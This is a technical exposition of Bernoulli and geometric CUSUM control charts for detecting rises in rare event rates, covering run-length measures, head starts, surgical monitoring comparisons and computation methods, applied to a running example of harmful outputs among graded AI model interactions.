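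The exact optimality theorem applies to a single target rate, and a chart tuned to one rise can be slow to detect another. Crowder (2023), in *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data*, faced this problem with an expensive electronic part made for the US Nuclear Security Enterprise. The acceptable failure rate was 0.5% and the unacceptable rate 5%, which gives a reference value of about 0.02. Because false alarms were costly, Crowder required a median of at least 8,000 parts before one occurred. Crowder then used simulation to compare several pairs of reference value and threshold that met this requirement. Pairs with a higher threshold detected rises to 1% or 2% sooner but rises to 3% or more later. Crowder cared more about the smaller rises and chose a reference value of 0.0105 with a threshold of 3, which in effect tunes the chart to a failure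 rate of about 1.9%.

When run on past records, that chart signaled near part 1,800, where four failures had occurred within 61 parts. The problem did not persist, and the failure rate over the whole record was only 0.2%. The theorem assumes that a raised rate stays raised until the chart signals, so it does not show how well a CUSUM detects a short-lived problem like this one.

The theorem also concerns only the average delay. When the failure rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, Crowder's chart takes a median of 881 parts to signal, but one run in twenty signals within 172 parts and one in twenty takes more than 3,500.

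The delay is usually shorter than in the worst case, because the total is often somewhat above zero by chance when a rise begins. The operator might also start the chart above zero on purpose, which is called a head start. *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process* (Bourke, 2021) showed that the standard reference value is not the best one in either situation. For a doubling, the standard formula gives 0.693 times the average gap between events at the baseline rate, or 69,300 interactions in the running example. Bourke compared two charts with a head start of half the threshold and an average of 100 events between false alarms. The chart with the standard value needed an average of 7.93 events to detect the doubling, while the chart that used 0.755 instead of 0.693 needed 7.75.

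That is a saving of about 2%. The largest saving in Bourke's tabulated designs was 10%, for small rises and charts that give a false alarm as often as every 25 events. Mousavi and Reynolds likewise conclude that the exact choice of target rate is not critical. An operator can therefore use the standard formula without much worry, since the errors in the baseline estimate described earlier do far more harm.

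Even the best possible chart can be slow. At two events a day, an average delay of 9.8 days means about 20 harmful outputs occur before the signal. Moustakides's theorem implies that no other method using the same zeros and ones can lower this worst-case figure without more frequent false alarms. To lower it without them, the operator would need to grade more interactions or use a measurement more informative than a yes-or-no outcome.

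### Updating only when an event occurs

Between events, the Bernoulli CUSUM can only fall or stay at zero. It can therefore signal only at an event, and the operator can skip all the steps in between. Let Y be the number of interactions since the previous event, counting the new event itself. The updated total is then

G(j) = max(0, G(j − 1) + m − Y)

after event j. A gap shorter than m raises the total and a longer one lowers it. Gaps between independent events follow the geometric distribution, so statisticians call this chart the geometric CUSUM. In the running example, it needs about one update a day instead of 100,000.

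Chang and Gan (2001), in *Cumulative Sum Charts for High Yield Processes*, gave the exact correspondence between geometric and Bernoulli CUSUM charts. A geometric CUSUM with threshold mh − m + 1 and starting value w signals at the same event as a Bernoulli CUSUM with reference value 1/m, threshold h and starting value (w + m − 1)/m.

This follows from comparing the two totals just after an event. There, m times the Bernoulli total always equals the geometric total plus m − 1. Suppose this holds after one event. During the gap, the Y − 1 harmless interactions each lower m times the Bernoulli total by 1, unless it is already at zero, and the new event then adds m − 1. The result is

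max(0, G + (m − 1) − (Y − 1)) + (m − 1) = max(0, G + m − Y) + (m − 1)

which is the new geometric total plus m − 1. The relation therefore holds after every event. For the textbook design the geometric threshold is 320 − 61 + 1, or 260, and for the running example it is about 384,500.

A geometric chart that starts at zero corresponds to a Bernoulli chart that starts at (m − 1)/m, as though an event had just occurred. A Bernoulli chart that starts at zero stays there until the first event, which takes 1/p interactions on average, and then behaves like the geometric chart. The geometric chart's head start therefore shortens the average time to a signal by exactly 1/p interactions. In the textbook design, Saccucci and colleagues found that it shortened the average time between false alarms from 29,249 interactions to 29,149, and the time to detect the target rate from 527 to 487. In the running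 example, it would shorten the 365 days between false alarms by one day and the 9.8 days to detection by half a day. Some researchers overlooked this difference and concluded that the geometric chart was more sensitive.

Convenience determines the choice between the Bernoulli and geometric CUSUMs. Saccucci and colleagues suggest the geometric version when people update or review the chart by hand, and the Bernoulli version when data collection is automatic or the user also wants to detect a fall in the rate. Operators using the geometric version must record the number of graded interactions at each event, because clock time alone is misleading when traffic varies.

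At very low rates, the geometric chart is nearly the same as one that plots the time between events on a continuous scale. Bourke found that tables of reference values and thresholds for the continuous chart also work for Bernoulli and geometric charts if the baseline rate is at most about 0.5%. The baseline rate in the running example is far below that limit.

### Evidence from surgery

Surgeons have the most practical experience with this chart. Patients differ in risk, so surgical teams usually score each operation against the patient's own predicted probability of death, p. To detect a rise in the odds of death by a factor R, the scores are

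- for a death, ln(R / (1 − p + Rp))
- for a survival, ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp))

With R = 2, a death adds 0.67 if the patient's predicted risk was 2%, but only 0.43 if it was 30%. Survival subtracts 0.02 for the first patient and 0.26 for the second. When all the risks are tiny, each event adds about 0.693 and every patient, with or without an event, subtracts their own predicted risk. Ignoring resets, the total is then about 0.693 times the observed number of events, minus the expected number.

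Many surgeons prefer a simpler plot of the cumulative difference between observed and expected deaths, which is easy to read because its height is a number of patients. A common version, the variable life-adjusted display, shows expected minus observed deaths, so the line rises when results are good. Because the plot has no reset, a surgeon's earlier good results can hide a later decline.

In *Debate*, Steiner and Woodall (2016) compared the two methods in four scenarios, using patients of equal risk. They simulated 10,000 CUSUM charts per scenario, tuned them to detect a doubling of the odds of death, and set the thresholds to give a false alarm about every 1,300 patients. For the simpler plot, they used published results from an earlier simulation of the same scenarios. The table shows the share of charts beyond their limit at selected patient numbers.

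| Scenario | At patient | Observed-minus-expected plot | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality of 5%, as expected | 200 | 3% | 3% |
| Mortality of 2% instead of 1%, from the start | 50 | 8% | 5% |
| Mortality of 2% instead of 1%, from the start | 200 | 21% | 32% |
| Mortality of 10%, with six deaths in a row at patients 94 to 99 | 100 | 32% | 100% |
| Mortality of 10%, then 12.5% after patient 100 | 200 | 7% | 12% |

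The doubling from 1% to 2% should suit the simpler plot because it starts with the first patient, before any credit has built up. More of the simpler plots were beyond their limit at patients 25 and 50, but the CUSUM charts led from patient 75 onward. Steiner and Woodall expect the CUSUM's advantage to be much larger if the doubling comes later.

The CUSUM was certain to get a perfect score for the six deaths in a row. At an expected mortality of 10%, each death adds 0.60, so six in a row add 3.59, enough to cross the threshold of 3.4 from any starting value. The simpler plot's 32% is more informative because it shows how often earlier results hid an extreme run of deaths.

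Neither method did well in the last scenario. The CUSUM was tuned to detect a rise from 10% to about 18%, but the actual rise was much smaller. If it had been tuned to the actual rise, it would have signaled in 15% of cases by patient 200.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers did not set the two methods to the same average time between false alarms, although the shares in the first scenario are similar. They also counted only the charts that were beyond the limit at a given patient, so they missed charts that had crossed it earlier and come back. Neither weakness seems large enough to overturn the result, which is to be expected given the lack of a reset.

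Steiner and Woodall recommend the CUSUM, but suggest that surgeons who like the simpler plot keep it on display and run a CUSUM in the background for the signals. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, combined the two in one plot. When the CUSUM signals, their software colors the stretch of the simpler plot since the CUSUM was last at zero, and reports how many more adverse events occurred in that stretch than expected. An operator could use the same display to show colleagues roughly when a rise began and how many extra harmful outputs it had produced.

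Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues (2023), in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R*, list several free packages for the basic chart, including two, spc and vlad, that help compute average run lengths. They also point out that coding outcomes causes a delay. If the outcome is death within 30 days, a team has to wait up to 30 days before it can code a surviving patient as 0.

Adverse events are far more common in surgery than harmful outputs are among model interactions. Cordier and colleagues used records of 10,974 operations by 45 surgeons in Lyon, and 19.2% of the operations led to a major adverse event, about 19,000 times the running example's baseline rate. At 19.2%, a surgeon sees 28 events in about 145 operations, while the operator has to grade 2.8 million interactions to see as many. Each good outcome also lowers the CUSUM by far more in surgery, relative to the increase from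 an event. In Steiner and Woodall's scenarios with 10% mortality, about six survivals cancel the increase from one death, while in the running example it takes some 69,000 harmless interactions to cancel the increase from one event.

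## Choosing a measure of false alarms and delay

In the running example, the chart averages 365 days between false alarms and takes an average of 9.8 days to detect a doubling. Both averages assume that the chart starts at zero. Other starting points give different averages, and research papers that mix averages from different starting points have ranked charts wrongly.

### Where the chart starts

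- The zero-state average counts from a chart at zero. For delay, this means that the rate rises at the moment the chart starts.
- The head-start average counts from a chart that the operator has deliberately started above zero, usually at half the threshold.
- The steady-state average counts from a moment when the chart has already run for a long time at the baseline rate.

The table compares them for the textbook design (baseline 1 in 100, target 2.5 in 100) and for the running example, with the same threshold in every row. The textbook figures are exact values from Saccucci and colleagues, measured in interactions. The running example again uses the Poisson approximation.

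| Starting point | Textbook, to a false alarm | Textbook, to detection | Running example, to a false alarm | Running example, to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 29,249 | 527 | 365 days | 9.8 days |
| Steady state | 28,981 | 488 | 361 days | 9.0 days |
| Head start of half the threshold | 27,880 | 335 | 345 days | 6.3 days |

The starting point hardly affects the time to a false alarm, because the total usually falls back to zero many times before one occurs. It affects detection more, because detection takes days rather than months. In the running example, a head start shortens the detection time by about a third and the time to the first false alarm by only 6%. Raising the threshold from 6.55 to 6.63 would restore the time to the first false alarm to 365 days and add about two hours to the detection time.

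A head start helps only when the chart is new or the operator has just restarted it, for example after a repair that may not have worked. If the rate is at baseline, the total soon drops, and from then on the steady-state figure describes the chart better. Saccucci and colleagues recommend a head start of half the threshold, which DuPont used for most of its more than 100,000 daily CUSUMs.

Statisticians define the steady state in two slightly different ways. The conditional version averages over charts that have not yet given a false alarm. *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* (2018) describes the cyclical version, which restarts the chart after each false alarm. Saccucci and colleagues prefer this version because it is closer to how people use charts. The restart value has little effect on the delay. In the textbook design, the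 steady-state delay is 488 interactions if the chart restarts at zero and 484 if just below the threshold.

The steady-state delay is the most useful measure when the rate may rise at any time. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024) also prefer it in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, and they warn that some methods with good zero-state results detect later changes poorly. The head-start delay is the right measure for a problem already present when monitoring starts. The zero-state delay is the worst case for a CUSUM, so it is still useful as a guarantee. For false alarms, the operator should calculate the measure from the chart's actual starting value.

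The choice between calendar time (ATS) and interactions (ANOS) depends on what the operator wants to limit. False alarms take up staff time, so a limit per year makes sense. The harm done before a signal depends on the number of events, which is the ANOS multiplied by the event rate. In the running example, the steady-state delay is 900,000 interactions, or 18 harmful outputs, at any traffic volume. If the graded interactions were a 1% sample of all traffic, about 1,800 harmful outputs would occur across all traffic before the signal.

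### Why the average misleads

An average of 365 days between false alarms does not mean that the operator can expect a quiet first year. While the rate stays at baseline, a chart that has run without a false alarm for six months is hardly closer to one than it was after one month. This makes the run length close to exponentially distributed, so the probability of a false alarm within t days is about

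1 − e^(−t / ARL)

with the ARL in days. For t = 365 and an ARL of 365, this is 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Half of all runs end within 253 days and one in ten within 38, but one in ten lasts more than 840. If the operator restarts the chart after each false alarm, a year at the baseline rate brings none with a probability of about 37%, one with the same probability, and two or more with a probability of 26%.

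An operator can instead start from an acceptable probability of a false alarm and work back to the threshold. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) does this for a chart of a process's variance by limiting the chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 observations to 25%. With a known baseline, that requires an average of about 3,450 observations between false alarms. The next table does the same for the running example, limiting the chance of a false alarm in the first year to 25% in the second column and 5% in the third.

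| | One false alarm a year on average | 25% chance in a year | 5% chance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 6.55 | 8.3 | 10.8 |
| Average time between false alarms | 1 year | 3.5 years | 19.5 years |
| Chance of a false alarm within 30 days | 8% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Chance within 90 days | 22% | 7% | 1% |
| Chance within a year | 63% | 25% | 5% |
| Half of runs end within | 253 days | 2.4 years | 13.5 years |
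| Average time to detect a doubling, from zero | 9.8 days | 13 days | 17 days |

(The exponential formula slightly overstates the risk in the first weeks, because a chart that starts at zero needs time to build up. For the first column, the chance of a false alarm within 30 days is nearer 7%.)

Reducing the chance of a false alarm in the first year from 63% to 5% adds about a week of delay. That is worthwhile if each alarm leads to an expensive investigation, but not if it only means reading twenty transcripts.

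The exponential formula also provides a check on a chart already in use. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* describes a 2016 test of a related chart on heart-attack patients. With an average of 180 measurements between false alarms, the formula predicts an alarm within 60 measurements for 28% of patients whose potassium level has not changed. The actual share among survivors was 39%. With a stricter threshold and an average of 1,203 measurements between false alarms, the predicted share was 5% and the actual share was 23%. The researchers concluded that potassium levels also change in patients who survive. But a poor model of normal variation would also produce extra alarms, and the comparison can't show which explanation is correct.

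*Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026) gives lower limits on the average time to a false alarm for simpler rules that test each day separately. If the chance of a false alarm on any day is at most α, whatever happened on earlier days, the average time to the first false alarm is at least 1/α days, and the average time to the kth is at least k/α. If the chance is at most α on each day considered alone, but the days may depend on each other in any way, the average time to the first false alarm can fall to (1 + 1/α)/2 days but no lower. The rule that signals on any day with five or more events has an α of 0.00366, so dependence between days could reduce its average from 273 days to 137, but no lower. Bursts of events within a day raise α itself, which lowers these limits.

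### Objections to the average run length

In 2008 the statistician Yajun Mei questioned whether the average run length to a false alarm is always informative. Mei showed that when the baseline is uncertain, a chart that detects changes after a finite delay can have an infinite average time between false alarms.

The earlier table of estimation errors gives a milder example. The chart in the running example gives a false alarm every 80 days if the estimate is 20% too low, and every five years if it is 20% too high. If the two errors are equally likely, the average interval is 2.6 years. This is misleading, because half of such charts give more than four false alarms a year. Averaging the alarm rates instead gives a much less misleading figure of 2.4 a year.

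Mei proposed the expected false alarm rate as a measure, and Schmid and Knoth (2008) examined it in *Discussion on "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative criterion?"* Another 2008 reply with the same title agreed with Mei and proposed limiting the local probability of a false alarm instead. For a CUSUM with a known baseline, this would change little, because an average of 365 days to a false alarm is nearly the same requirement as an 8% chance of one in any 30 days. The two can differ greatly when the baseline is estimated, and the local probability is then the safer one to limit.

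Woodall and Faltin raised a different objection in *Rethinking Control Chart Design and Evaluation* (2019). Researchers usually compute the average time between false alarms at one exact baseline and treat any departure from it, however small, as a change to detect as quickly as possible. Many real changes are too small to matter in practice, so Woodall and Faltin proposed replacing the single baseline with a range of acceptable values. An indifference region, where either an alarm or no alarm is tolerable, separates this range from the values that the chart must detect quickly.

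*Optimized control charts using indifference regions* responds to their call with a method that keeps the average run length but computes it at the edge of the acceptable range. The researchers tested it on simulated measurements with a harmless seasonal swing of one standard deviation. Standard CUSUM and EWMA charts (the latter plot a weighted average that favors recent data) signaled many times, while charts adapted with the method signaled once or twice. In another test, the adapted charts did not signal during two temporary shifts of one standard deviation and immediately detected a lasting shift of three.

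The same approach would suit an operator whose baseline drifts a little from week to week. If up to 1.2 harmful outputs a day is acceptable, the operator could set the chart to give an alarm once a year at that rate and tune it to detect two a day. At one a day, false alarms would then come about every 6.6 years. The chart would respond more slowly, taking 15 days instead of 9.8 to detect a rise to two a day when it starts from zero. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether 1.2 a day really is acceptable, which is a matter of judgment.

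Zwetsloot and colleagues, including Woodall, add that the average run length is most useful when people stop the process at a signal, which is common in factories but seldom possible in health care or social media monitoring. For those settings they also suggest measures such as the percentage of real changes that the chart detects. They advise setting the false-alarm interval according to the costs of false and missed alarms, although most research uses 200 or 370 plotted points. In one study of mosquito counts linked to dengue, researchers chose an interval of ten years.

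### When the rate changes

Delay also depends on when the rate changes relative to the events. A new system prompt or a software update can raise the rate at any moment, usually partway through a gap between events. In a 1973 paper on equipment failures, Lorden and Eisenberger assumed that the rate rises immediately after a failure. This simplifies the mathematics because each gap then falls entirely under either the old rate or the new one.

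Bourke worked out the average length of the gap that contains such a change. The part after the change lasts until the next event at the new rate, so it averages 1/p1 interactions. The part before the change runs back to the previous event. A stream of independent events looks the same in either direction, so looking back from an arbitrary moment is like looking forward, and this part averages 1/p0. The whole gap therefore averages

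1/p0 + 1/p1

In the running example, the gap in progress when the rate doubles averages 150,000 interactions, or a day and a half. Ordinary gaps average one day before the change and half a day after it. The gap around the change is longer because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. A gap raises a geometric CUSUM only if it is shorter than 69,315 interactions, and this one averages more than twice that, so the first gap to end after the change tends to look like evidence that nothing is wrong.

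The steady-state delay depends on when the change is assumed to occur. In the textbook design, it is 488 interactions if the change can come at any moment and 425 if it comes right after an event. In the running example, the delays are 9.0 and 8.0 days. Saccucci and colleagues consider a random moment more realistic in general. Assuming that the change comes right after an event fits cases in which the event causes the change, as when a breakdown damages a machine or a user finds a harmful prompt and immediately shares it. A comparison of two charts has to use the same assumption for both, because the assumption alone can make one chart's delay look shorter.

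### How a hidden head start misled researchers

Chang and Gan made a similar mistake when they concluded, in 2001 and again in 2007, that the geometric CUSUM chart was generally more sensitive to increases than the Bernoulli chart, even though their 2001 paper also proved the two equivalent.

One of their comparisons used a baseline rate of 0.0003 and a target rate of 0.0018. They started both charts at zero and set each to give a false alarm about every 30,000 observations. The geometric chart took 1,018 observations on average to detect the target rate, and the Bernoulli chart took 1,514, almost 50% more.

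Only the geometric chart had the built-in head start described earlier, although the starting values looked equal. Saccucci and colleagues wrote each chart in its Bernoulli form and recomputed the averages for both thresholds from both starting points.

| Threshold | Starting point | Average observations to a false alarm | Average observations to detect the target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 (Chang and Gan's geometric chart) | Just after an event | 30,021 | 1,018 |
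| 1.75 | Zero | 33,354 | 1,574 |
| 1.69 (Chang and Gan's Bernoulli chart) | Just after an event | 26,668 | 958 |
| 1.69 | Zero | 30,001 | 1,514 |

Chang and Gan compared the first row with the last. When both charts start from the same point, the supposedly better one is slightly slower and gives slightly fewer false alarms, as expected from its higher threshold. Its whole advantage comes from skipping the wait for the first event, which averages 1/0.0018, or 556, observations at the target rate.

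The effect was so large because these thresholds are below 2. Two events close together are therefore enough for a signal, and the hidden head start takes the place of the first. The head start makes little difference in the running example, where the threshold is much higher.

A steady-state comparison should have exposed the mistake, since the head start no longer matters once a chart has run for a long time. Chang and Gan made one in 2007, using 500,000 simulated runs for each rate, and again found a shorter average delay for the geometric chart, 1,331 observations against 1,434 for the Bernoulli chart. But Saccucci and colleagues calculated an exact value of 1,439 for that geometric chart, and their simulation of the same size gave 1,440. With so many runs, chance would explain an error of only a few observations, so they attributed the discrepancy to a faulty simulation. The exact delay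 for the Bernoulli chart was 1,434, nearly the same as for the geometric chart.

Other charts based on the gaps between events can have the same hidden advantage. One simple chart signals whenever a gap is shorter than a fixed limit, which is 61 items in an example from Saccucci and colleagues. If the event rate rises to 10%, this chart takes an average of 10 items to signal when it starts as though an event had just occurred. It takes 20 from the worst starting point, after a long stretch without events, and 16 in steady state. Reporting only the first figure makes the chart look much faster than it will be in use.

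### The best reference value for steady-state delay

Bourke searched for the reference values that give the shortest steady-state delay, for nine sizes of increase and ten false-alarm rates, and tabulated them as alternatives to the usual value. In all 90 cases, the best value was larger than the usual one when expressed as a gap between events. Each day without an event then lowers the total by less, so the total tends to be higher when an increase begins. The threshold also has to be higher, which is a disadvantage only for a chart that starts at zero.

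For a doubling of the rate and an average of 300 events between false alarms, the best value is 0.735 times the average gap at the baseline rate. The usual formula gives 0.693 for a doubling and 0.735 for a 1.8-fold rise, so the best chart for detecting a doubling is one tuned to a slightly smaller increase. That chart shortens the delay by 0.8%, or less than two hours in the running example.

Much of the 10% saving mentioned earlier for a 1.5-fold rise may come from more evenly spaced false alarms rather than from better detection. The best reference value for that rise is 1.406 times the average gap, so the total tends to grow even when nothing has changed. The threshold is 19.3, and a total starting at half that would reach it after about 24 events at the baseline rate. The chart is set to average 25 events between false alarms, so it behaves rather like a timer. A timer that went off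 at every 25th event, whatever the rate, would sound about 13 events after a randomly timed change, not much later than the 11.4 events that the usual CUSUM needs. Nearly all the other savings in Bourke's table are below 3%.

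## Computing run lengths at very low baseline rates

To choose a threshold, the operator needs to know the run lengths it will produce. Statisticians calculate these because observing them is impractical when false alarms occur once a year. The standard exact method is easy at a baseline of 1 in 100 but takes much more computation at 1 in 100,000. But very low rates also simplify the problem, because run lengths barely depend on the baseline when the operator measures time in expected events.

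### The exact method

The next value of a Bernoulli CUSUM depends only on its current value and the next outcome, so the CUSUM is a Markov chain. Brook and Evans showed in 1972 how to use this property to compute a CUSUM's run lengths.

As before, let the reference value be 1/m, so that in units of 1/m an event adds m − 1 and any other interaction subtracts 1. Let T(i) be the average number of interactions to a signal for a chart that starts at i, and let p be the actual event rate. The next interaction counts as one, and the chart then carries on from its new value, so

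T(i) = 1 + (1 − p) T(i − 1) + p T(i + m − 1)

T is zero when the total is at or above the threshold. When the total is zero, a harmless interaction leaves it there, so T(0) replaces T(−1).

This gives one equation for each possible value below the threshold. To write them all at once, let R be the table of probabilities of moving from each of these values to each other one in a single interaction. If T now stands for the whole column of averages and 1 for a column of ones, then T = 1 + RT, which rearranges to

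T = (I − R)⁻¹ 1

where I is the identity matrix. The solution covers every starting value, including any head start. For the steady-state average, one weights the entries of T by the share of time that the chart spends at each value. In the textbook design (baseline 1 in 100, target 2.5 in 100), Saccucci and colleagues found that the total is at zero about 40% of the time.

A small chart with m = 3, a threshold of 1 and an event rate of 10% illustrates the method. The total can be 0, 1/3 or 2/3 without a signal, and the chart signals whenever two events fall within three consecutive interactions. The first three columns of probabilities below form the matrix R.

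| Current total | Moves to 0 | Moves to 1/3 | Moves to 2/3 | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

The three equations are

- T(0) = 1 + 0.9 T(0) + 0.1 T(2)
- T(1) = 1 + 0.9 T(0)
- T(2) = 1 + 0.9 T(1)

Substituting the second equation into the third gives T(2) = 1.9 + 0.81 T(0). The first simplifies to T(0) = 10 + T(2), so T(0) = 11.9 / 0.19, or 62.6 interactions. If the chart starts at 2/3, just after an event, the run length is 52.6 interactions because it excludes the average wait of ten interactions for the first event.

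For this two-event rule there is also a shortcut that works for any m. After an event, the next one comes soon enough to trigger a signal with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(m − 1). If it comes too late, the total has already returned to zero and the wait begins again. The average number of further events is therefore one over that probability, and each takes 1/p interactions on average, which gives

T(0) = 1/p + 1 / (p (1 − (1 − p)^(m − 1)))

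With a baseline of 1% and m = 61, the formula gives 321 interactions between false alarms, and with m = 25 it gives 567. Both agree with the values Saccucci and colleagues obtained from the matrix.

### Why low rates make it heavy

The number of possible values below the threshold is m times the threshold, which is 320 for the textbook design and about 453,800 for the running example. Written out in full, the running example's matrix would have 206 billion entries and take up about 1.6 terabytes. If the baseline rate falls by a factor of ten, m rises tenfold and the matrix grows a hundredfold.

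Nearly all of those entries are zero, because each value leads to only two others. The basic equation can be turned round to give each average from two higher ones:

T(i − 1) = (T(i) − 1 − p T(i + m − 1)) / (1 − p)

A program can treat the average just below the threshold as an unknown and work down to zero, writing every other average in terms of it. The equation for T(0) then gives the unknown's value. This takes one pass through the list, and a computer can do 453,800 steps quickly. *A linear-time method for computing the ANOS of Bernoulli and Poisson CUSUM charts* (Pollard, Davis and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm whose running time also grows only in proportion to the number of values.

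Updating only at events simplifies the matrix less than one might expect. The geometric CUSUM has 260 possible values in the textbook design and about 384,500 in the running example. Since a gap between events can have any length, the chart can move from one value to many others, and about two-thirds of the entries in the running example's matrix are nonzero. Bourke treated the gaps as continuous and divided the range below the threshold into 800 cells. For one chart, this gave an average delay of 9.32402 events. A simulation with 25 million runs gave 9.32367, with a standard error of 0.00071, so 800 cells were enough.

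Simulation benefits much more from updating the chart only when an event occurs. The standard deviation of the run length to a false alarm is about equal to its mean, so 10,000 simulated runs estimate the mean with a standard error of about 1%. Simulating every interaction, at 36.5 million per run, would require 365 billion random outcomes. Simulating the gaps between events instead requires one random number per event, or 3.65 million in all, which a laptop can generate in seconds.

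Small differences between charts can still go unreported. In 2012, Szarka and Woodall reported the same simulated figure for the textbook design, 29,201.6 interactions between false alarms, for three versions of the average. Saccucci and colleagues calculated exact values of 29,149 for a geometric chart starting at zero, 28,980 for the steady state and 28,419 for the steady state just after an event. The last value is 26 standard errors from the simulated figure, too far to be explained by chance. Szarka and Woodall seem to have simulated only the first version and copied the result for the other two.

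### A formula for a pocket calculator

Two short formulas give nearly the same answers. They follow from Abraham Wald's approximations for sequential tests, which assume that the total lands exactly on the threshold when the chart signals. Let r be the ratio p1/p0, and let b be the threshold on the log-likelihood scale, which at low rates is h ln r. For a chart starting at zero, with time measured in average baseline gaps (days, in the running example), the approximations are

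- to a false alarm: (e^b − b − 1) / (r − 1 − ln r)
- to detection of the target rate: (b + e^(−b) − 1) / (r ln r − r + 1)

The denominators are 0.307, the average daily fall of the total at the baseline rate, and 0.386, its average daily rise at the doubled rate. With h = 6.55, b is 4.54 and the formulas give 287 days at the baseline rate and 9.2 days at the doubled rate. The exact figures are 365 and 9.8 days.

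The error arises because an event usually carries the total past the threshold. David Siegmund developed corrected diffusion approximations, which allow for this overshoot by raising the threshold in the formula, and Reynolds and Stoumbos applied them to the Bernoulli CUSUM. At low rates, the correction is about a third of an event. When the total has no overall trend, the step from one record high to the next is uniformly distributed between zero and one event. Larger steps are more likely to cross the threshold, so the average overshoot is the mean of the squared step divided by twice the mean step, or (1/3) / (2 × 1/2) = 1/3.

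Raising h to 6.88 in the formulas makes b 4.77 and gives 366 days and 9.8 days. The same correction also works well at the textbook design's much higher baseline. With that design's own Bernoulli scores, it gives about 29,400 interactions between false alarms, compared with the exact 29,249. *The SPRT chart for monitoring a proportion* (1998) used corrected diffusion approximations for a related chart and also found them very accurate. Corrected approximations are less reliable when the threshold is only one or two events, because a third of an event is then a large adjustment.

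### One table for every low baseline

The formulas contain r and h but not p0. A gap between events exceeds y interactions with probability (1 − p)^y, which for small p is almost e^(−py). Multiplying a gap by p0 expresses it in expected baseline events. In these units, gaps approximately follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 at the baseline rate and 1/r at the target rate. The chart compares each gap with m, which in the same units is close to ln r / (r − 1). This also depends only on r, so two charts with the same r and h behave alike, whatever their baselines.

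In the limit, the chart becomes the exponential CUSUM, the continuous time-between-events chart mentioned earlier. The next table gives its run lengths when it is tuned to detect a doubling and starts at zero.

| Threshold | Average events between false alarms | Average events to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 22 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 53 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 116 | 14.2 |
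| 6 | 245 | 17.7 |
| 7 | 506 | 21.2 |

Dividing the second column by the baseline rate and the third by the doubled rate converts the entries to interactions. A threshold of 6 gives a false alarm every 245,000 interactions if the baseline is 1 in 1,000, and every 2.45 billion if it is 1 in 10 million. Each one-event increase in the threshold from 3 upward slightly more than doubles the false-alarm interval and adds about three and a half events to the delay.

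These entries come from an exact formula. Suppose N(x) is the average number of events still to come when the total is x, and a is the average number of events in m interactions at the actual rate. Looking at what can happen in the next instant gives

N′(x) = a (1 − N(x) + N(x + 1))

with N equal to zero above the threshold. Because the slope at x depends on the value one event higher, one solves the equation from the threshold downward. The average number of events to a signal for a chart starting at zero is then

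N = W(h)² / (W(h) − W(h − 1)) − Σ (W(h − j) − 1)

where the sum runs over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, as long as h − j is not negative. The function W is

W(x) = Σ (−a(x − j))^j e^(a(x − j)) / j!

with the sum running over whole numbers j from 0 up to x. In the running example, a is 0.693 at the baseline rate and 1.386 at the doubled rate. With a threshold of 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/(1 − e^(−a)), the low-rate version of the two-event rule, and gives the table's first row. Its terms alternate in sign and become enormous when the actual rate is far above the target, so a program then needs extra digits of precision.

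W is a scale function, a standard tool in the theory of processes with random jumps. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) describes how an optimality proof for the Poisson case used scale functions to solve equations of this kind. El Karoui, Loisel and Salhi (2017), in *Minimax optimality in robust detection of a disorder time*, also counted delays and false alarms in events. They allowed the event rate to vary randomly over time, as long as the change multiplies it by a constant factor. Counting in events suits that problem because events arrive faster in busy periods and slower in quiet ones even when nothing is wrong.

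The exponential limit becomes more accurate as the baseline rate falls. For the textbook design, it gives 276 events between false alarms, while the exact figure is 292. For a design that Mousavi and Reynolds used, with a baseline of 1 in 1,000, the limit gives 50.4 events and the exact figure is 50.8. The error falls from about 6% to 0.6% as the baseline falls tenfold, which suggests an error of less than 0.01% for the running example. The limit is even more accurate for detection times, with an error of 0.4% in the textbook design.

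Bourke tested the approximation by converting exponential designs to geometric ones. To detect a doubling from 0.5%, with an average of 100 events between false alarms, Bourke's table gives a reference value of 0.762 and a threshold of 3.5977. Multiplying both by the average of 199 good items between events and rounding gives 151 and 716, and the resulting chart averages 102 events between false alarms. At a baseline of 0.2%, three converted designs with targets of 100, 200 and 300 events averaged 100, 203 and 305. At 2%, designs with the same targets averaged 101, 238 and 277. Rounding to whole items probably explains the scatter, since one item is a much larger part of a short gap between events. Bourke therefore limits the method to baselines up to about 0.5%.

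The earlier tables in Bourke's *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart* (2018) cover baselines from 4% down to 0.1%, with rules for extrapolating to 0.01%. The running example's baseline is ten times lower than that, but the exponential tables apply to it directly.

The scaling assumes that the gaps are exponential. Bourke also tried gaps from the Weibull distribution, which has a shape parameter that equals 1 in the exponential case. With a shape of 0.9, which makes very short and very long gaps somewhat more common, a chart designed to average 300 events between false alarms averaged only 170. The delay in detecting a doubling barely changed, from 17.3 events to 16.6. When events are even mildly clustered, the calculated delays are therefore more reliable than the calculated false-alarm rate. *A series expansion formula of the scale matrix* (2021) derives exact results for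 another family of gap distributions, the phase-type family, which describes waiting times made up of several random stages.

### How finely the threshold can be tuned

Raising the threshold by a whole event multiplies the false-alarm interval by roughly r, so the smallest step, 1/m, multiplies it by about r^(1/m). A step therefore changes the interval far less in the running example than in the textbook design. The lower the baseline, the more precisely the operator can meet a false-alarm target, whereas the opposite is true with daily counts.

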